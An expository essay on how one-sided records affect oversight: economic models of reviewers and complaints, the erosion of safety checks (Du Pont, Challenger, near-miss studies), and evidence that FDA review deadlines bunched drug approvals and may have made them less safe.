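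If the overseer would reject the agency's preferred version, the agency has to put in more effort that the overseer can see. This makes further effort more costly, so the agency cuts back on effort that the overseer can't see. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule's quality is 4√o + 4√u, where o is observed effort and u is unobserved effort, and that the agency's cost is (o + u)²/2. An agency left alone would choose one unit of each and produce a quality of 8. If it needs two units of observed effort to win approval, it cuts unobserved effort to about 0.59 and quality rises to 8.7. Splitting the same total effort evenly would have raised quality to 9.1.

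In some cases the overseer gets a better rule than it would without the power to reject, though the agency wastes some effort. In other cases the agency gives up, and sometimes this prevents a rule that both sides would have preferred to the existing law if the agency could have shown all of its work.

The gain in quality shows that partial measurement doesn't always make things worse, but the result doesn't carry over to cost-only reporting. The overseer in this model treats visible effort as a sign of quality and demands more of it, whereas someone reading a list of late reviews sees a longer review only as a delay.

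### Complaints and reputations

An applicant who is refused can complain, but a stranger whom a wrongful approval will injure usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, modelled an official who uses information that is right with probability q to decide whether to grant a benefit that the claimant always wants. The claimant knows which decision is correct but complains only about a wrongful refusal. A supervisor investigates some decisions and penalises the official for any mistakes.

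Let r₁ be the chance that the supervisor investigates a complaint, and r₂ the chance that the supervisor checks an approval that nobody complained about. An official who thinks that a claim is bad will refuse it only if

(1 − q)·r₁ ≤ q·r₂

The left side is the risk of punishment for an honest refusal, and the right side is the risk of punishment for giving way. Suppose the official is right 80 percent of the time, and the supervisor investigates every complaint and one in five approvals. An honest refusal then carries a 20 percent risk and giving way carries a 16 percent risk (80 percent times one in five), so the official approves a claim that is probably bad.

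In the version of the model where the cost of investigating rises with the square of the rate, a supervisor would choose those investigation rates if officials were always honest. To make honesty worthwhile, the supervisor has to ignore about 5 percent of complaints, all of them valid, and check about 24 percent of approvals. Both risks are then 19 percent. Prendergast adds that the supervisor may want to make officials wait longer than would otherwise be efficient, because an official who has gathered more evidence has less to fear from a complaint. Longer waits would make an office look bad on a list of late reviews.

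Prendergast thinks the model fits best where the people who lose from a wrongful approval don't know about it or can't organise. Much safety review meets this description. The model fits less well when a bad approval leads to an injury that people can trace to the official.

There is good evidence that complaints can have this effect, although it comes from policing. After a corruption scandal, the Los Angeles Police Department began in 1998 to investigate every complaint from the public, and complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per reported crime then fell 40 percent by 2002. "Drive and wave" was the officers' name for avoiding trouble by not engaging with suspects. In November 2002, the department, struggling with a backlog, let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. The arrest rate returned to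 its 1998 level by 2006. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department's arrest rate did not fall and recover in this way, even at stations surrounded by areas the city police patrolled.

The reversal and the comparison with the sheriff's stations make it hard to attribute the fall in arrests to a general change in crime. But fewer arrests are not necessarily a loss, especially in a department with a record of abuse. After the department relaxed the rule, officers' use of force per crime rose by 35 percent. Homicides in the city rose by 49 percent between 1998 and 2002 while they stayed flat in the sheriff's areas, but Prendergast warns that homicide trends in the two areas differed before the change.

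Officials may also give way because criticism would damage their reputations, even if no one can punish them. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, developed a theory of regulators who want to do the right thing but also want to look competent. The working paper behind the article, Leaver (2007), describes a regulator who should be tough on an electricity company if its costs are low and generous if they are high. More able regulators read the evidence correctly more often. The company knows its costs and threatens to publicise any mistake that hurts it, while keeping quiet about mistakes in its favour.

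Suppose half of regulators are able and read the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other half do so 60 percent of the time. If everyone follows the evidence, outsiders who see a tough decision turn out right will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 percent. If it turns out wrong, they will put it at 20 percent. They can't check a generous decision, so they stay at 50 percent. When the evidence favors toughness, an able regulator who makes a tough decision can expect outsiders' estimate to average 56 percent. A less able one can expect only 44 percent, and so would look better by being generous. If less able regulators care enough about their reputations, they will sometimes ignore evidence that they should be tough.

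Leaver shows that the bias disappears if outsiders learn the quality of every decision, because regulators then cannot hide their mistakes. It also disappears if outsiders learn the quality of none, so a one-sided record can be worse than no record. If outsiders hear only about decisions that were too generous, the bias reverses and less able regulators become too tough.

Leaver tested the theory with data on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990. State commissions set the utilities' prices and could open a formal review when costs fell. Commissioners with short terms need another job sooner, so they should worry more about their reputations and open fewer reviews. Under the rival theory, that companies buy favours from regulators, long terms should lead to fewer reviews because they give the two sides time to build a corrupt relationship.

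The data favoured the reputation theory. Lengthening commissioners' terms from five years to six raised the estimated chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for utilities whose costs had fallen most, and had no effect for those whose costs had risen most. Household electricity bills were also about $20 a year lower where terms were a year longer. In a simpler comparison, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 percent to 5 percent in five states that changed their commissioners' terms, mostly by shortening them, compared with a fall from 57 percent to 24 percent in states that kept long terms.

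The records didn't consistently show whether the company or the commission had opened a review, so Leaver counted both. Companies open reviews to raise prices, but the lower bills suggest that these requests don't explain the result. Commissioners with longer terms may also have learned to do the job better. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners would have lost much experience. That makes learning a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study also measures reputation only through the length of a term, and nobody varied what the public record contained.

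### Conflicting remedies

The four models have conflicting implications for managers. Prendergast would have a manager ignore some valid complaints, while Leaver would have the manager encourage more complaints from the other side, for instance by subsidising consumer forums. They differ partly because Prendergast's 2003 model assumes that only one side can complain. The later study of Los Angeles recommends strengthening the voice of both victims and suspects.

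Electricity customers at least receive a bill, so they can notice a mistake more easily than the people a safety review protects. Even crime victims often can't tell whether the police neglected their case. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints that the Los Angeles police department upheld concerned a failure to investigate properly. Prendergast therefore suggests checking unsolved cases at random. Random checks of approvals seem better for safety review too, since they don't depend on the people at risk noticing an injury that hasn't happened yet.

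The models also lead to different conclusions about whether reviewers must be forced to disclose their work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson think force is unnecessary, because an agency that has done good work wants the overseer to see it. They would make disclosure easier and hire overseers who can understand the science. But the agency in their model has no weakness to hide. In Leaver's model, less able regulators benefit when outsiders can't judge their decisions, so she recommends independent public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes. If the quality of reviewers varies a lot, which seems likely, voluntary disclosure will probably miss the ones who most need checking.

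They also disagree on how demanding an overseer should be. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that an overseer who is more hostile to regulation than the public is can be useful if the agency's main fault is laziness, as long as the agency doesn't give up. But forcing an agency to work harder only adds to the waste if it already works hard toward the wrong goals and its effort uses up money that the public needs elsewhere.

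Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is the easiest remedy to adopt, since managers only have to stop rewarding speed. An office could still publish its average delay for applicants to see, as long as it didn't judge individual reviewers by that figure. But the remedy works only if reviewers are willing to do careful work without a reward.

### Professional pride

Many people are willing to do some work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking even if no one pays them extra for it, and their argument for fixed wages relies on such motives. The builder in their example enjoys working but doesn't care which task he works on, which is why any bonus for punctuality has such a drastic effect. A builder who took pride in the details would give up less of that work for a small bonus.

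In the review-depth model, pride raises v. Suppose fear of blame alone gives a reviewer a v of 0.05, so there is no review and the total cost is $200 million. If concern for the people at risk raises v to 0.5, the reviewer spends about 23 days and the total falls to $43 million, which is $3 million more than the lowest possible total. Pride can therefore prevent most of the damage even when reviewers are not perfectly selfless.

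Concern for reputation can also help, depending on who is judging. Able regulators in Leaver's model welcome scrutiny of their tough decisions because they expect to be right. Colleagues who read the same files can judge approvals as well as refusals, so a good reputation among them may reward careful work in a way that a good reputation among applicants does not. The official in Prendergast's model cares only about pay and effort, so the model probably overstates how often committed people give way.

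Pride doesn't always overcome these incentives, though. Many Los Angeles officers presumably cared about catching criminals, yet over 90 percent of those surveyed in 2003 agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being proactive. And if a board can't tell which of its refusals averted harm, even its most conscientious members don't know whether reading more slowly would do any good.

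## Why would a procedure wear away over time?

The reviewers in those models face fixed incentives, but a procedure can run for decades, and each year's record may change how much people value it. Suppose a chemical plant requires a second engineer to check every change to its pipes. In the first year the check works, and the records show 400 hours of engineers' time and no leaks. A manager who has to save money asks what the 400 hours achieved, and nobody can identify a leak that the check prevented. The manager limits the check to major changes, which take 150 hours. There are no leaks the next year either, so the cut looks like a success and gives the next manager a precedent for another.

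A leak may come years later, when the manager has changed jobs and nobody connects it with the missing check. It may also never come, because the second engineer may never have caught anything important. The managers would make the same cuts either way, because they reason that nothing went wrong and the plant can therefore do without the check.

### What can ten quiet years show?

In one possible world, A, the plant's risk of an accident is 5 percent a year without the procedure and 0.5 percent with it. In another, B, the risk is 0.5 percent a year with or without the procedure.

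| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with the procedure | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of ten quiet years with the procedure | 95% | 95% |
| Yearly risk without the procedure | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an accident within ten years of dropping it | 40% | 5% |

In both worlds, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.995^10, or about 95 percent. A manager who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should therefore still think so after a quiet decade.

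A manager who dropped the procedure would eventually learn which world they were in, but very slowly. Even in world A, the plant would have a 77 percent chance of going five years without an accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, five accident-free years should lower the manager's probability of being in world A only from 50 percent to 44 percent. Ten such years should lower it to 39 percent.

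Whether 39 percent is low enough to justify dropping the procedure depends on the costs. If the procedure costs $1 million a year and an accident costs $100 million, the procedure saves an average of $4.5 million a year in accident costs in world A and nothing in world B. It is worth having as long as the chance of being in world A is above about 22 percent, so a manager who dropped it and had ten quiet years should bring it back. It would take about 27 quiet years to justify leaving it out, and most managers would have called the cut a success long before then.

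Silence is completely uninformative in the example because the two worlds have the same risk while the procedure is running. If the procedure in world A cut the risk only to 2 percent, a quiet decade would be slightly more likely in world B, and the manager's probability for world A should fall from 50 percent to 46 percent. Managers can also use evidence other than accidents. In world A, the second engineer is probably finding serious mistakes in the drawings, and a plant that kept a list of them could learn more in two years than from decades of counting leaks.

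### Skipped maintenance at Du Pont

The best-documented version of this loop comes from factory maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked. It treats a process's capability, such as a machine's hourly output, as a stock that slowly grows with investment and shrinks with wear.

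A manager who needs more output can press workers to work harder. The workers give up their breaks first, and when that isn't enough they skip maintenance, training and paperwork. Output rises at once because the machines no longer stop for servicing, and the machines keep running well for a while because of past maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period". When the machines start to fail, output falls, the manager presses harder, and workers have even less time for maintenance.

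Managers can also overestimate how much extra work pressure produces. In one example, a manager wants six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work, which the manager can't see. The manager concludes that the employees had been slacking and that pressure gained six hours, three times the actual gain of two, and will probably use more pressure next time.

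In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found in an internal study that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in the industry. Yet its equipment was available 10 to 15 percent less. Repenning and Sterman attribute this to cost cuts like those that followed the 1973 oil crisis. A plant has to repair a critical pump when it breaks, so managers could save money only on planned maintenance. More pumps then broke, and mechanics had to leave planned work to repair them. Operators who were behind on production became less willing to stop a working pump for servicing.

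A team at Du Pont built a model of the problem and turned it into a game, so that staff could experience years of neglect and recovery in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the team's programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 percent. The plants that joined may already have been better run, but the gap is large. Company-wide job cuts then weakened the programme. One team member had complained that managers would take people off the work as soon as problems decreased, and that problems would then increase again.

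Neglected pumps break within months or years, and the repairs appear in the accounts, so Du Pont could discover its mistake by comparing itself with other companies. A plant that weakens safety review by cutting its second engineer's hours has lower costs every year until there is an accident, so its mistake is harder to notice. Neglect at Du Pont also led to more neglect, because the breakdowns used up the mechanics' time. A weaker safety review doesn't slow anyone down, so the pressure for the next cut has to come from somewhere else.

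### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that this pressure is always present in a competitive business. Rasmussen pictured work as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the company goes broke, beyond another the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the last there are accidents. Managers push work away from the financial edge, and workers look for ways to save effort. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. They tend to keep the variations that save money or effort, so work drifts towards the edge where accidents happen. Safety campaigns push work back from that edge, but only while someone keeps them going.

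Backup protections can hide this drift. Suppose a plant has 50 dangerous faults a year and four independent checks, each of which catches 90 percent of the faults that reach it. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four, so the plant can expect an accident about every 200 years. If one department drops its check, the plant can expect an accident every 20 years, and the department will probably see no difference. If a second department does the same, the plant can expect one every two years. Each department may have made a reasonable decision, assuming the other three checks were working.

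Rasmussen saw this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, docking and timetables, each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen also cites court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. All these cases ended in catastrophe, so they can't show how often organisations drift and then correct themselves.

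The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose even more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. Damage appeared again on later flights, some of it worse, but every shuttle returned safely. Each time, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. NASA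 managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the warning.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules, including the formal procedure for accepting a known risk, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. NASA had kept detailed records of the damaged rings, so its problem was not cost-only reporting. A log of warning signs gives little protection if people take each safe return as further proof that the damage is tolerable.

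### Experiments on near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but was caught in time or happened to end well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people react to near misses that ended well by luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed.

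In a second set of studies, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated rover that could suffer wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. If that is right, giving managers an accurate probability may not be enough to stop them from removing a check.

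In related work on hurricanes, experts showed the effect too. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate.

People's response to a near miss seems to depend heavily on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

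Some evidence from real storms points the other way. PreventionWeb describes a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year and did not find one. The needless evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions. Evacuating for a storm that turns away is closer to a false stop than to a lucky escape, so this doesn't directly contradict the experiments. But it suggests that people can still be willing to repeat a costly precaution that achieved nothing.

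None of the participants in these experiments were deciding whether to cut a safety procedure. The experiments support one step of the loop, in which a good outcome makes people feel safer than they are. They don't show how often that feeling leads an organisation to cut a check.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Budgets provide more direct evidence of what happens to precautions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its permanent features could not explain the result, and removed national swings.

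Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. In a separate calculation, based on a 1 percent rise in relief across the whole country, they put the cost of one extra vote at roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, yet they estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over time. These are averages, and the next dollar might prevent less damage if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

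From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief, and by the 2004 election this had fallen to 5 cents. Most of this change came from relief spending, which grew more than thirteenfold per person. Preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism, rose and fell before dropping from $1.59 a person in the 2000 cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle, a drop that Healy and Malhotra attribute to the government shifting its attention to terrorism.

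The result fits the idea that voters don't reward prevention because they can't see the floods it averts, but perhaps the explanation is simpler and voters just like receiving money. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and spending on shared needs such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes, even though debris removal is easy to see. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

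Later research casts doubt on the idea that voters don't care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for it. But people may support preparedness without changing their vote because of it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study that found people opposed the spending because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If so, telling people what a precaution achieves might do more to protect it than another disaster would.

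### When checks grow instead

Many procedures have grown over time. Congress capped environmental impact statements at 150 pages, which suggests that agencies had not spent the previous decades shortening them. More pages don't always mean a closer review, and people can stop carrying out a procedure's steps even as more are added on paper, as when surgical staff tick a checklist without doing the checks. But some of the growth is real. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see.

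A disaster can even strengthen precautions elsewhere. In January 2005, California's water department warned that the Central Valley's levees were a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, and the supporters' ballot argument cited Katrina.

This kind of concern can fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra note that in late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it. A similar pattern had followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to improve the city's levees and planned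 to finish in 1978, but it moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

Checks seem to last longer where accidents happen often enough to keep reminding people of the danger, and where investigators can trace each accident to a particular fault. Rasmussen describes aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires as accidents of this kind, and says that safety in these fields has improved through the study of each major accident. Nuclear safety can't rely on this method because even one meltdown is unacceptable. Designers of nuclear plants have to calculate the risk in advance, and operators then have to keep testing whether each protection works as the calculation assumed. A safety review that guards against rare harms but isn't tested in this way probably erodes most easily.

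Even when a disaster can be traced to a weak check, the check will be strengthened only if someone has both the authority and a reason to do so. After the Lakanal House fire, British officials under pressure to cut regulation delayed the review that the coroner had requested.

Managers can help keep a procedure from wearing away without waiting for an accident. Design World reports a study of problems recorded on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. When NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects, staff were more likely to recognise near misses. Such leaders may also encourage better reporting in general, so some of the apparent improvement could be a change in what people wrote down.

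It also helps if managers expect the delay. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted Du Pont's maintenance game, its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Repenning and Sterman say that managers persisted because they had seen this happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. BP's managers could expect to see the pumps improve, but a manager who restores a safety review may see only higher costs for the rest of their career.

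Expanding a procedure after a disaster can be as poorly justified as cutting it after a quiet decade. In the two-worlds example, an accident is equally likely in either world while the procedure is running, so it doesn't show whether the procedure works. Managers would probably respond by adding more of the same checks, which would be useless in world B.

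## What happened when the US drug regulator had to report on its deadlines?

Drug approval is a good place to look for the effects of one-sided records, because the regulator makes many similar decisions and dates each one. For years after an approval, doctors and manufacturers report injuries, and the regulator sometimes adds a warning to the label or removes the drug from sale. Researchers can therefore check whether approvals made under the pressure of a reported deadline turned out worse than others.

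### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no firm time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long to approve drugs. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications within set times and to report to Congress every year on whether it had done so. Congress authorises the fees for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA hears from patients and doctors, then works out new goals with the industry.

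The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews.

The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing to approve a drug. A decision counts as on time if the agency sends the company a letter listing the faults that prevent approval, so a reviewer who still has doubts on the last day doesn't have to approve the drug. But a refusal can keep patients waiting for months while the company responds, and the company will object.

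*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by the political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, describes the pressure this puts on the agency. A missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone and could cost FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it appears years later, if at all. In the review-depth model's terms, the reviewer is held responsible for all of the delay but only part of the harm.

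### The report for 2025

FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* covers the year to September 2025. It lists ten review goals, each for a different kind of submission. For a drug with a new active ingredient, FDA aims to decide within 6 months if the drug has priority and within 10 months if it doesn't. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. To meet a goal, FDA has to decide on 90 percent of that kind of submission on time.

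FDA met all ten goals for submissions it received in fiscal year 2024. For those it received in fiscal year 2025, it was meeting eight when the year ended, with many reviews still open. It was missing the other two because of one late decision each. It was on time for six of seven priority applications for drugs with a familiar active ingredient, and for five of six resubmitted requests to add a new use to an approved drug. FDA points out that in groups this small, one late decision is enough to miss a 90 percent goal. In the 2024 group, it was late on 48 manufacturing changes but still met the goal because there were 1,411 in total.

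If FDA misses a goal, it has to explain what went wrong in an appendix called a corrective action report. If it meets every goal, the law instead requires it to recommend ways to "improve and streamline the human drug application process". So FDA has to write about making reviews faster or simpler either way, but these instructions don't require it to consider whether it reviewed any drug too quickly.

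FDA also charts the median time from receiving an application to first approving it, with 2025 figures of 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. These match the goals for new active ingredients once the two-month check is added. The priority median has been 8.0 months for five years in a row, although the latest three figures are estimates. Another chart shows that 68 percent of the standard applications from 2024 won approval in the first round of review, up from 56 percent the year before. Either better applications or more lenient reviewers could explain this rise.

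Early in the report, FDA says it leaves out some large parts of its work, including "the ongoing monitoring of drug safety in the postmarket setting", because the goals don't cover them. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024* gives the same explanation. In both reports, FDA also credits the fee programme with cutting review times "without compromising its rigorous standards", but readers can't check this claim against figures for how many dangerous drugs the agency stopped or let through.

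FDA does report on some safety work. It can require a special safety programme for a drug with serious risks, and companies submit plans for assessing these programmes. FDA answered 85 percent of those plans within 90 days, against a goal of 70 percent. When it approved priority drugs on condition that the company run further studies, it gave enough notice of the condition in 8 of 10 cases, which just met the goal. Companies also submit plans for testing whether people can safely use products such as injection pens. FDA answered 86 percent of these on time, short of its 90 percent goal.

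The FDA report also describes Sentinel, a system that searches health records for signs that drugs are hurting people. The centre that handles most drugs reported spending $7.5 million on it and published an assessment of its work on the due date. The centre for vaccines and other biological products expected to miss the same date because it had lost staff, though a summary table lists the commitment as met.

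Most of these entries again measure how quickly the FDA replied or published something. A table of changes in the average staff hours spent on each type of application comes closest to measuring review depth, but hours can fall either because reviewers read less or because they get better software.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to find out whether the deadlines changed when FDA made its decisions. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. They adjusted for the size of the agency's staff and for differences between large companies.

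Standard drugs provide the clearest test because their deadline changed from 12 months to 10 months for those submitted after a 1997 law. The table gives each month's estimated approval rate relative to a baseline without a deadline, so 1 means no change.

| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
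| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it. Priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, had a rate of about 17 in month six, compared with 2 in month four and 1.5 in month eight. A general improvement in efficiency wouldn't produce peaks like these. Some monthly estimates are imprecise, and the drop just after the 10-month deadline is not statistically significant, but the overall pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

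The table also has smaller peaks three months after each deadline, including one in month nine for priority drugs. These probably come from extensions, since the FDA can add three months when a company sends in major new information during the review.

### Are drugs approved near a deadline less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first major study of this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the agency later withdrew it for safety reasons or gave it a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline, 14 percent had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

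The FDA disputed the data. Its own approval dates differed from the study's, and it couldn't reproduce the results. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, told reporters that the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and that the deadlines were "guidelines". An FDA spokesperson said that the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary, as KFF Health News reported.

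Carpenter rechecked the records and published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too, and he put his raw data online.

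The corrected rates imply that about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, as did about 11 of the other drugs. If the 88 had been as safe as the others, about 4 of them would have had serious problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs in thirteen years. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the argument about approval dates mattered a great deal, because if four of the 13 had been put in the wrong group, the rates would become 11 percent and 7 percent, which is no longer a convincing difference.

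The larger analysis by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, the year the company applied, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already existed for the same disease, and how many earlier approvals the company had. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs also received about 70 percent more safety alerts. The FDA and manufacturers were somewhat more likely to discontinue particular doses or forms of them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

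The figure of 6.9 is very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. Its standard error gives a range of about 1.5 to 32 times the odds. For black-box warnings, the range is about 1.2 to 8.7. The study is good evidence that there is an effect, but much weaker evidence of its size.

It also gives a plausible explanation of how haste could do harm. FDA and the company usually settle the wording of a drug's label near the end of a review, including who shouldn't take the drug and what doctors should watch for. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and had to rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee once the deadlines existed. They found weaker evidence that FDA skipped committees more often in the last two months before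 a deadline, and this result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

### Could harder cases explain the result?

The FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to decide early. Reviewers may approve the easy ones quickly and leave the difficult ones until the deadline, in which case the drugs themselves, rather than rushed reviews, would explain the later safety problems. The controls for disease and novelty help, but they can't account for information that only the reviewers saw, such as a worrying laboratory result.

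A simple version of this explanation, that harder drugs just take longer, doesn't fit very well. If it were true, the hardest drugs should be those that the FDA approved after the deadline. The studies put these in the comparison group, which should have made the drugs approved near a deadline look safer.

But FDA had probably refused some of the late drugs in the comparison group at first, and approved them only after the company supplied more data or changed the label. Those drugs had better evidence behind them as well as a longer review, so a good safety record for them wouldn't show that two more months of reading would have helped the drugs approved at the deadline. Carpenter himself said in 2008 that he couldn't identify any single drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

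Deadline extensions make the comparison even harder. A standard drug approved in month 13 may have been approved just before an extended deadline, but a study that counts from the original deadline would treat it as unhurried. This could be one reason the two sides' data differed. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA deputy director said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, whereas only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data did. If many of the comparison drugs were also rushed, the studies would probably understate the effect of rushing.

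Nardinelli and colleagues at FDA (2008) and Schick and colleagues (2017) also published evidence that challenges the original finding. The deadlines almost certainly changed when FDA approved drugs. They probably also made some approvals less safe, though that is much less certain.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule tells them to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined more than 8,000 approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

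Cohen and colleagues suggest that this happens because officials like to clear their desks before a break. In years when a regulator had approved few drugs by November, it approved especially many in December. Formal review targets don't explain the pattern, because they run from the date of each application. An annual quota wouldn't explain it either, at least in the United States, where the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September.

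In the United States and the European Union, the only places with data on side effects, drugs approved in these surges later drew more reports of harm. The US data, which were more detailed, included more reports of hospitalisations and deaths for these drugs. The link was stronger for drugs approved in the busiest Decembers. A drug that more people take will draw more reports even if it is no more dangerous, so Cohen and colleagues also ran checks on the US data to account for how widely people used each drug.

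Researchers checked whether regulators saved their hardest cases for December. Drugs approved that month were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they work than drugs approved in other months, and they had not been under review for unusually long. Companies also did not time their applications so that the decision would fall in December. These checks are better than any done for the formal deadlines, though they can't measure everything a reviewer knows about a drug.

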